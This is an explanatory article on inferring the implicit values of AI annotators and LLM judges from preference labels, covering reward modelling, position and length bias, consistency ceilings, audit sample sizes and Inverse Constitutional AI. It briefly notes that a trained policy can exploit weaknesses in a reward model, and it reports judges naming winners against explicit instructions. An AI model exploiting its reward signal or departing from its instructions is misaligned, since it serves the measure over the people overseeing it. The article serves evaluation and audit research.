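# Recovering the Implicit Values of AI Annotators from the Preferences They Label

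## What AI annotators do and what their labels can reveal

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons, in which a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the marked ones. People did all of this judging at first, but language models now do much of it. A model in this role is called an AI annotator, or an LLM judge when the purpose is evaluation. Its habits of choice shape the labels in a dataset that may hold hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The labels usually come with no reasons attached, so an auditor has to infer the habits from the labels themselves.

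One pair shows the difficulty. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, put the same two responses before 21 language models and seven people. Fifteen of the models preferred response A and six preferred B. The models also compared the responses attribute by attribute: 20 found more detail in A, 19 found it more polite, 19 found it more verbose and 18 found it warmer, while 17 found B more direct. What rule led the fifteen to A? "Prefer the warmer response" would do it, and so would "prefer the more detailed response" or "prefer the wordier one". Of the 87 attributes in the comparison, 72 drew more votes for A than for B, and each of those supplies a rule that fits the majority label. The people saw the same differences, since all seven called A warmer and B more direct, yet they split four to three in favour of B. (A majority of one among seven is thin evidence that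 people and models disagree here, but it does show that seeing a difference and rewarding it are separate matters.)

### From a label to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator chose the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source.

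The usual next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any single response a score. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other response and $r$ the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so the labels cannot determine an absolute level of quality.

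The reward model then stands in for the annotator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training also penalizes the policy more the further it moves from its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but a language model supplies some or all of the labels.

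Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. In effect, DPO replaces the score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how close the policy stays to the reference.

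Both routes assume that a choice between two responses comes from two separate scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that labels from people or AI systems need not arise that way. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the score-based pattern closest to the real one, averaged over the pairs in the data. For example, suppose an annotator picks A over B for its detail, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity, each time with 90% consistency. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, so the reward model loses three strong preferences that are clear in the labels. For an audit of the annotator, the labels are therefore better evidence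 than the reward model trained on them.

### Where AI labels enter current training

Labelling by written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which also introduced the term RLAIF. A language model read a conversation, one principle and two responses marked (A) and (B). The probabilities it gave to the answers A and B, rescaled to sum to one, became the label. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the model had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The method produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, while people still supplied the 135,296 about helpfulness. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that published the paper, replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document, still called a constitution. Its model Claude uses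 the document to construct several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses".

AI labels have spread since then in large part because they are cheaper. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a preference label at a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a frontier model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This consistency can help an auditor, because it leaves regularities in the data. But a developer can't remove the bias by collecting more labels from the same annotator, since that only averages out the noise.

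The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current pipeline in unusual detail. For each prompt, the developers of this Japanese and English model family sampled four responses from their own model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then scored each response. For most prompts, it gave a score from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2, and they discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for DPO on the smaller model and 144,131 on the larger. Because the annotator scores each response separately and never compares two directly, explaining a label means explaining how it scored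 each response.

The length filter addresses the tendency of LLM judges to prefer longer responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, notes this tendency in judges like the GPT model in its own pipeline. Capping the length ratio at 1.5 limits the effect but doesn't remove it, since a response 40% longer than its rival can still win because of its length.

AI labels are also used to train reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on a curated subset of 26 million. In the first stage, several language models labelled pairs after being shown similar human-labelled examples, and the researchers merged their judgments to reduce the bias of any single model. An audit of such labels therefore recovers the combined tendencies of several models.

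### Told, predictive and causal principles

The question "which principles did the annotator apply?" can mean three different things: which principles the developer told the annotator to apply, which principles predict its labels, or which principles caused those labels.

The instructions are the easiest to obtain, if the developer publishes them, but they don't fully explain the labels. Even under *Constitutional AI*, with its short list of 16 principles, an auditor would need to know which principle was randomly drawn for each comparison. The instructions also often fail to determine an answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A offers two options and mentions cost; response B picks one option and stays within twelve words. The rubric lists all four features as merits but gives no weights. If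 the first two carry 35% each and the others 15% each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. An annotator that picks a winner has therefore added a premise of its own. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion.

They then tested how readily models do this. Six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, received the exact result on each criterion and an explicit instruction to declare the pair undetermined when the criteria conflicted, rather than count up a majority. All six handled every case without a conflict correctly, but on 1,345 conflicts they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In 577 instances a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and every one of those choices went to the response that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden deciding by majority.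 Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgments across three models. It helps less when the instructions don't explain how to handle trade-offs, and real instructions often don't. Given such a rubric and the full text of the responses, the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol failed to declare the premise behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

A cruder measure supports the same conclusion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts is explained by the scores the same judge gave on each stated criterion. The share ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, both older models. The paper attributes the rest to factors outside the rubric, but some of it could equally be inconsistency, because random variation in a judge's verdicts would also lower the share.

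Predictive principles come from the labels alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) poses the task as a search for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the original choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a label records a choice without its rationale, and reports that different search procedures can produce lists that reconstruct the labels equally well but differ substantially in content. In the PRISM pair about the president, for example, the winning response is correct, longer and more cautious, so a preference for any of these qualities could explain the label.

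Here, a principle caused a label if changing the response only in the respect the principle describes would have changed the annotator's choice, or at least the odds of that choice. Existing labels are rarely enough to show this, because politeness, detail and length tend to occur together, as they did in the *JudgeProfile* pair. Testing it requires an intervention, such as rewriting one response so that only its length changes and asking the annotator again.

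Whether to look for the causes of labels or only for features that predict them depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to repair the annotator needs the causes, because telling it to ignore length won't help if it was responding to warmth. Knowing which features predict the labels helps a lot in forecasting what a model trained on those labels might learn. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) present a method for finding features that predict labels. They concede that they cannot be sure these features influenced the annotators, but add that a model can learn a feature from the labels either way. If polite responses win because they happen to be accurate, the trained model may still learn to be polite.

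"Values" here means regularities in choice. An annotator values brevity if, other things equal, it tends to pick the shorter response. This does not show whether the model experiences a preference, or experiences anything. Anthropic's constitution leaves open whether Claude has some kind of consciousness, and label statistics cannot settle that question.

### Which part of the dataset belongs to the annotator

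A preference dataset is the product of three processes, which Movva and colleagues write as a factorisation. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the responses and $\ell$ for the label:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, \ell) = \Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot\Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

The first factor depends on who wrote or sampled the prompts, and the second depends on the models that generated the responses. Only the third, the probability of each label given a prompt and a pair of responses, describes the annotator.

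A simple count over the dataset mixes all three. Suppose an annotator always picks the more accurate response and ignores length, and the more accurate response is longer in 80% of pairs because a stronger and wordier model wrote it. The annotator will then pick the longer response 80% of the time. The same annotator would pick the longer response half the time if accuracy and length were unrelated in the pairs.

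The second factor also determines which preferences the labels can show. Movva and colleagues separate measurable preferences, features that differ between the two responses often enough for a preference to appear, from expressed preferences, features that predict which response annotators chose. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't reveal a preference for formality, however many are collected. They compared two datasets of human labels, both collected by giving people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and its pairs differ more in substance, such as attention to environmental issues. If an auditor compared the two sets of labels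 and concluded that one group of annotators cared more about the environment, the difference could be due to how the responses were sampled.

Real pipelines do not fit this factorisation cleanly, which matters for an audit. Some pairs have no annotator. *Olmo 3* builds part of its data by taking the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Those labels record which model wrote each response, so an auditor has to set them aside before drawing conclusions about the judge. In LLM-jp-4, the judge's scores determine which two of the four responses become a pair and whether that pair is kept, so the annotator shapes the second factor as well as the third. The filters also remove close calls and the pairs with the largest differences in length, where a preference for length would have been easiest to see. An auditor studying gpt-oss-120b as an annotator would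 want the scores for all four responses to every prompt, including those that never reached the training set.

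## Preparing the pairs and the comparison labels

A finished preference dataset usually holds one label per pair, collected with the responses in only one order. An auditor can't tell from these labels alone whether they reflect a preference for a kind of response, a preference for a position in the prompt, or chance. An auditor who can still query the annotator should therefore collect new labels before inferring any principle. The audit needs the annotator's exact configuration, labels with the responses in both orders, repeated labels of the same pairs, human labels on a shared subset, and a set of pairs held out for testing.

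### The annotator's configuration

An annotator is a model together with its prompt and sampling settings, and changing any of these can change the labels. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of responses repeatedly. Rewording the prompt without altering its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, also mattered. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

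An annotator's reasoning setting also affects its labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare news summaries of nearly equal length. One of the models was gpt-oss-120b, the annotator for the LLM-jp-4 data. At its default, medium reasoning effort, about 12% of its verdicts differed between identical calls. Switching to low effort changed 20% of verdicts, and switching to high effort changed 23%.

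The audit should copy the developer's configuration, even where a better one exists. Zarei and colleagues reduced order effects by 44% to 65% by letting the judge declare ties and having it write an analysis of each summary first. Those changes may be good for labeling new data, but an auditor who made them would be testing a different annotator from the one that produced the old labels.

Auditors should record model versions because hosted models can change without notice, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity*. Providers can also stop offering a model. When Zarei and colleagues tried to repeat their DeepSeek-V3.1 measurements, the original provider no longer offered the model without a dedicated deployment, so they had to use another host. An auditor should save the reported version, full prompt, settings and raw output of every call.

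### Position bias and the second order

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever response is in a particular slot in the prompt. To measure it, the auditor asks for each comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time. The annotator's preference is consistent if it picks the same response both times, and reversed if it picks the same slot.

Reversals are common, though their frequency varies widely. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges with reasoning switched off and found a median rate of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. In the summary comparisons of Zarei and colleagues, the rate ranged from 24% to 53%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent answers after a swap 31% of the time on average, and each did so at least 24% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge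 for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset of long responses.

Much of this variation comes from how close the responses are in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the ranking, but on only 66% of the closest.

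A model doesn't always favour the same slot either. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed itself, it chose the first slot 97% of the time on the school texts but 3% of the time on student essays. Other judges strongly favour one slot on a single dataset. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 position-biased samples for Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 794 favoured the second response and one favoured the first. An auditor therefore has to measure position bias on the audited pairs rather than borrow a figure from another study.

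Position bias can look like a value if one kind of response usually occupies the same slot. Suppose a warm-toned model wrote the first summary in every pair and a neutral model wrote the second. When Zarei and colleagues placed the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs, the second slot on 1%, and the same summary both times on 47%. Even if the warm summaries won only half of those consistent pairs, they would win 76% of the unswapped comparisons (52 plus half of 47), and an auditor would report a strong preference for warmth. Their results with the article after the summaries give 41% by the same calculation, which would look like a mild dislike of warmth.

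Real datasets have had this flaw. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, stored every correct answer in slot A, so Norman and colleagues had to randomize the order before using it. Without that step, a judge that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the reward model RRM-7B scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark in one order and 29.6 in another. Yagubyan's study has a similar problem because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, had also written every response A. It preferred response A on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a bias towards the first slot but acknowledges that the model's preference for its own writing could explain part of the result.

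Randomizing the order of the responses breaks the link between position and trait on average. Collecting labels in both orders also identifies the pairs on which position decided the verdict, which existing labels can't do. Clifford and colleagues balance their datasets by swapping A and B and flipping the label to match. This stops later steps from relying on position, but a response that the original annotator chose because of its position is still labeled as preferred.

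A pair whose label reverses when the responses are swapped can count as half a win for each response. Dropping such pairs would bias the audit towards easy comparisons, since reversals occur mostly in close ones. Annotators that score each response separately, as in LLM-jp-4, have no order to swap, but their scores distinguish less finely between responses. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found in preliminary tests that separate scoring often gave similar responses identical scores.

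### Repeated labels and the highest score to expect

The usual test of an inferred set of principles is its reconstruction accuracy, the share of held-out labels it reproduces. No set of principles can predict the random part of a label, so the annotator's own consistency puts a ceiling on the score. If $p_i$ is the probability that the annotator picks response A on pair $i$, the best possible prediction is whichever response is likelier, and the ceiling over $n$ pairs is

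$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

Two labels per pair, collected under identical conditions with caching switched off, are enough to bracket $C$. If the two labels agree on a share $R$ of pairs, then

$$R\;\le\; C\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2R-1}\right)$$

The lower limit holds when every pair is either certain or a coin flip, and the upper limit when all pairs are equally uncertain. When gpt-oss-120b had to choose a winner on the summaries, identical calls gave different verdicts 14.9% of the time, so $R$ is 85.1% and the ceiling is between 85% and 92%. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed only 1.6% of the time, so its ceiling is between 98% and 99%.

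With many repeats, an auditor can estimate the ceiling for each pair. Yagubyan collected 50 verdicts per pair at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% went against the majority, which implies a ceiling of about 86%. Those pairs were deliberately close in quality, so a typical dataset should have a higher ceiling. With few repeats, the larger vote share on each pair overstates the ceiling. Five labels of a true coin-flip pair must split at least 3 to 2, and their larger share averages 69%, although the true ceiling is 50%. To avoid reusing the same labels, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling on one half of the repeated labels and scores predictions on the other half.

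An annotator can give consistent labels on repeated calls and still be influenced by the order of the responses, which limits how many of its labels principles about content can reproduce. When the prompt placed the article after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same verdict on 96% of identical calls but changed which summary it preferred on 33% of pairs when the summaries were swapped. A principle about content favours the same summary in either order, so it can match only one of the two labels on each of those pairs. Across both orders, such principles can therefore reproduce at most 84% of the labels. Norman and colleagues found the same combination in Qwen 3 8B, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and the strongest position bias of their 21 judges.

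How good a score is depends on the ceiling. Clifford and colleagues' refined principles reach 65.5% on average, which would be close to the limit if the ceiling were 70% but would leave most of the annotator's rule unexplained if it were 98%. A score above the ceiling suggests an error. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphics, puts its ceilings at 74% and 77% and treats any accuracy above 78% as probably due to leaked test data. The model that applies the principles also adds noise. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, the same model asked twice which response a principle favoured gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, and different models agreed less often.

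### Human labels and held-out pairs

Human labels on some of the same pairs help the auditor separate the annotator's habits from preferences that most readers share. If people and the annotator both choose the more detailed response, the detail may have made it better, but the auditor needs to explain a preference for detail that only the annotator shows.

Jin and colleagues collected such a subset for a Chinese preference dataset. They had AI models label each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and had three doctoral students label 300 of the pairs. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs, while the six AI annotators agreed on 90% to 96%. The models may share tendencies that people don't, but the students could also answer "tie", which makes exact agreement harder. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points,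 which is small enough to detect a gap of this size but not a small one.

Agreement between AI and human labels also needs to be measured with the responses in both orders. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the researchers moved the human-preferred response from the first slot to the second.

Testing on held-out pairs catches principles that fit only the labels used to choose them. When Clifford and colleagues predicted each label by a majority vote over an unrefined list of principles, the predictions matched 69.5% of the labels used to select the list and 60.7% of the labels on new pairs. The pairs should be split by prompt, with swapped and repeated versions of a pair kept on the same side, so that the test set contains no comparisons used to choose the principles.

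### Traits on which the pairs differ

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference for a trait can be measured only if the trait differs within pairs. Suppose each unit of warmth $f$ adds $w$ points to a response's score. Warmth then contributes $w\,(f_A-f_B)$ to the score difference that determines the odds of choosing A over B. If the two responses in every pair are equally warm, this term is zero for any $w$, so the labels are equally consistent with a strong liking for warmth and a strong dislike of it.

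The choice of pairs made a large difference in Zarei and colleagues' data, even though the same four models judged both sets. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, with an average gap of 13 to 14 words between winner and loser. After every summary was held to a fixed length budget, the gap shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. An auditor who saw only the second set of labels would have badly underestimated the models' response to length.

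This check needs only the responses, so the auditor can run it before any labelling. The auditor lists the traits of interest and scores both responses in a few hundred pairs for each trait, by counting words or headings, or by asking a separate model which response is warmer. A trait's coverage is the share of pairs in which one response scores higher than the other. Clifford and colleagues similarly discard candidate principles that apply to fewer than 2% to 4% of pairs in a small sample. It also helps to check which traits are correlated, because high coverage alone won't separate their effects. If coverage is low or traits are correlated, the auditor needs new responses, either from more varied models or from deliberate editing.

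### How many pairs

Coverage also determines how many pairs the audit needs. If an annotator ignores warmth, and nothing else in the pairs goes along with warmth, the warmer response should win 50% of the covered pairs. The number of covered pairs needed to detect a different win rate is

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^{2}$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.5, $p_1$ is the true win rate, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real preference. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, they are 1.960 and 0.842. With a 55% win rate, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.419 = 1.399. Dividing it by 0.05 and squaring the result gives 783 pairs.

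Testing 40 traits at the 5% level would produce two false findings on average if the annotator ignored all 40 traits. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00125. This raises the first $z$ value to 3.227 and the number of covered pairs required to 1,653. A trait with 20% coverage needs five times as many pairs in total.

| True win rate | Covered pairs, one trait | Covered pairs, 40 traits | Total at 20% coverage, one trait | Total at 20% coverage, 40 traits |
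| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 4,904 | 10,344 | 24,520 | 51,720 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,653 | 3,915 | 8,265 |
| 60% | 194 | 411 | 970 | 2,055 |

Small audits miss most modest preferences. With 50 covered pairs, a trait must win at least 33 for the result to be significant, and an annotator with a true 55% preference for the trait reaches that number only about 8% of the time. Position bias increases the number of pairs needed. Suppose a third of an annotator's choices depend only on the position of the responses, and the rest favour a trait 60% of the time. If each pair is labelled once, with the responses in random order, the observed win rate falls to 56.7%, and the number of covered pairs needed to detect a preference on one trait rises from 194 to 440.

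Labelling 8,265 pairs in both orders costs less than $170 at Lambert's price for AI labels. Human labels cost more, so they usually cover only a subset of the pairs.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Labeling a pair repeatedly or in both orders makes its label more reliable but doesn't increase $n$. Four responses to one prompt form six pairs, but those pairs share responses and so carry less information than six pairs from different prompts. For this reason, Zarei and colleagues treat some of their significance tests as only descriptive. An auditor with several pairs per prompt should compute uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, and should spend any extra budget on new prompts before more pairs from existing prompts.

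## Extracting principles in plain language

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI) presents a method in which a language model proposes the principles behind an annotator's labels. This reverses Constitutional AI, which turns principles into labels. The model reads labelled pairs, suggests why the annotator chose as it did, and tests these explanations across the dataset. The method can find preferences that an auditor would miss by testing only a list of suspected ones.

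### The objective and the algorithm

ICAI looks for the constitution $c$, a list of at most $n$ principles, from which a model $M$ can best reproduce the labels:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \big\{\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c|\le n\big\}$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that $M$ produces with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The limit $n$ keeps the list readable and reduces overfitting, since an unlimited constitution could contain a separate principle for every pair. The researchers mostly set $n$ to 5.

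The algorithm can't search every possible sentence, so it generates many candidate principles and keeps the ones that test well. In the generation step, a model sees one pair at a time, with the preferred response marked, and proposes several principles of ten words or fewer that may explain the choice. By default it does this twice, with different prompts. The first requests any likely principles. The second requests principles that name a bad trait, and includes the claim, usually false, that the annotator was looking for bad responses. The researchers used two prompts because they found it hard to get both kinds of principle from one. The second prompt is important for an audit because a model that has to justify a choice may never suggest that the annotator likes padding.

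This produces many near-duplicates. In the clustering step, an embedding model converts each principle into a vector, so that principles with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. The subsampling step draws one principle at random from each cluster.

A model then tests the principles. It receives a pair without its label, along with a batch of principles, and states whether each principle favours response A, favours response B or does not apply. The prompt forbids ties and asks for a vote on every principle "even if you are unsure". The algorithm compares these votes with the labels and discards principles that are wrong more often than right or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. Optionally, it clusters the leading principles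 again and keeps the best from each cluster to avoid repetition.

To check the finished constitution, a model reads it and chooses between the responses in each test pair. The model is told to follow the principles where they apply and pick at random where they don't.

Newer versions of the software released with *Inverse Constitutional AI* repeat the votes on principles to improve their quality, which takes about three times as many model calls. The software ignores ties, so an auditor who wants to count a reversed pair as half a win for each response can't enter it as a tie. The auditor can instead enter the pair twice in the testing step, with opposite labels. Every principle that covers the pair then gains one correct and one incorrect vote, so its place in the ranking doesn't change.

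### Coverage, accuracy and the ranking

A principle's coverage, like a trait's, is the share of pairs on which it favours one response. Its accuracy is the share of those covered pairs on which it favours the response that the annotator chose. With $N$ pairs, the score that ICAI uses for ranking, its net gain, is

$$\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}=N\times\text{coverage}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

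*Inverse Constitutional AI* reports both numbers for a set of possible biases. GPT-4o-mini generated and tested 400 candidates on 1,000 human-labelled pairs. The researchers picked the worrying ones by hand and had the same model test them on more than 13,000 further pairs. These included all 648 pairs of AlpacaEval, a set of human-labelled comparisons between answers to instructions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for AlpacaEval.

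| Select the response that... | Coverage | Accuracy | Pairs covered | Correct | Incorrect | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| provides a numbered list format | 12.2% | 73.4% | 79 | 58 | 21 | +37 |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80.4% | 52.2% | 521 | 272 | 249 | +23 |
| uses more formal language | 6.8% | 56.8% | 44 | 25 | 19 | +6 |
| feels more casual and friendly | 67.3% | 43.8% | 436 | 191 | 245 | −54 |

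The list principle's 73.4% accuracy overstates how much it explains, because it makes no prediction on 569 of the 648 pairs. With random guesses for those pairs, it would reproduce about 53% of the labels. The length principle covers four in five pairs, but this coverage also overstates how much it explains, because its predictions are hardly better than chance. With random guesses for the remaining pairs, it would reproduce about 52% of the labels.

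Net gain combines coverage and accuracy but does not measure how certain the result is. If a principle covers $m$ pairs and is unrelated to the labels, its net gain varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 9 for the list principle and 23 for the length principle. The list principle's gain is therefore four standard deviations above zero, while the length principle's is only one, which could easily happen by chance.

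On the larger datasets, the length principle has a higher net gain than the list principle. On 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chat models, the length principle had 97.1% coverage and 57.1% accuracy, which gives a net gain of about 705, ten standard deviations above zero. The list principle's net gain was 573. On the PRISM pairs the gap was wider, at about 1,118 to 573. The order of the two principles therefore depends partly on how often the responses in a pair differ in length or in formatting, which is determined by the models that wrote them.

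The last line of the table shows a weakness of the filter. The casual-and-friendly principle has the largest effect of the four, but the filter rejects it because that effect is negative. The opposite principle, "uses more formal language", can't replace it because the voting model applied it to only 44 pairs, compared with 436 for the casual principle, which puts it below the 10% cut-off. A constitution built from these candidates would therefore omit the clearest pattern among them. An auditor should read the strongly negative principles as well as the positive ones, and should keep in mind that coverage depends on the principle's wording and the voting model as well as on the trait.

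In small samples, the cut-off does little to exclude principles that match the labels by chance. Ten per cent of 65 pairs is about seven. A principle unrelated to the labels has a 6% chance of getting at least six of seven right, so about six in 100 such principles would do so.

An auditor also can't add up net gains, because principles overlap. For instance, responses with numbered lists may also tend to be longer, in which case the same labels count toward both a principle favoring lists and one favoring length. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, therefore add a third measure, contribution, which is how much the accuracy of the whole set drops when one principle is removed. But if a set contains two versions of the same principle, removing either one may change nothing, so both can have a contribution of zero even though the annotator follows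 them closely.

### Tests with planted rules and reversed labels

*Inverse Constitutional AI* tested its method on three small datasets, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose labels followed known rules. Each dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The rules in the "orthogonal" dataset favored cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream, all matters on which a model should have no strong view. Labels in the "aligned" dataset favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the "unaligned" dataset reversed those labels.

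Without a constitution, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 38% of the orthogonal labels, all of the aligned ones and none of the unaligned ones. With an extracted constitution, it matched 87%, 92% and 84% respectively, averaged over six runs. The orthogonal data contained exactly three rules, but constitutions of three principles matched only 75% of its labels, while constitutions of ten matched 90%. Extraction and scoring used the same 30 pairs, so the results don't show that the principles would work on new pairs.

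The best constitution for the orthogonal data favours cats and lemon, as expected, but two of its five principles favour blue, whereas the paper says the labels favoured green. The median constitution also favours blue. The best constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would be very hard if ten of them had rewarded green. The most likely explanation is that the labels favoured blue and the paper describes them incorrectly. If so, the method recovered the rule in the data despite that error.

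For a harder test, the researchers used AlpacaEval, where four people had labelled each pair. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and scored them on 65 others, once with the majority labels and once with every label reversed to simulate an annotator whose preferences the model doesn't share. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one (54% to 72% across individual runs). With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for scoring, the figures were 34% and 61%. A small reward model fine-tuned on the same reversed data reached 38% on the smaller set and 50% on the larger.

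These gains are real, but they are weaker evidence for the individual principles than they seem. Inverting each of GPT-4o's unaided choices would have matched 72% of the reversed labels in the smaller test, more than the average constitution did. A single instruction to choose the worse response might therefore do as well as five principles. The researchers similarly suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's preferences can bring out an "opposite persona", which then reverses choices that none of the principles cover. One extracted constitution includes an instruction to prefer "incorrect or nonsensical logic", which could be enough on its own to cause this reversal.

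The score also depends on the model that applies the constitution, which later work calls the executor. With constitutions written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39% of the reversed labels, compared with 36% without them. Claude 3 Opus was given only one constitution, which raised its score from 24% to 59%, while GPT-4o reached 70% with the same constitution. A low score can therefore mean that the principles are wrong or that the executor can't follow them.

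An ablation, which removes parts of the algorithm to see what they contribute, gave the following average agreement over six runs.

| Dataset | Full algorithm | One generation prompt | No removal of duplicates | No testing or filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal | 86.7% | 82.2% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Aligned | 92.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Unaligned | 84.4% | 62.8% | 83.9% | 31.1% |
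| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66.4% | 65.9% | 70.0% | 40.8% |

Testing and filtering matter most by a wide margin. Without them, the algorithm picks its constitution at random from the clustered candidates, and agreement falls by 23 to 53 percentage points. A model's first guess at why an annotator chose a response is therefore not much use until it has been tested on other pairs. Removing duplicates has mixed effects. Repeating a principle seems to help when the executor tends not to follow it, but results vary too much between runs to be sure.

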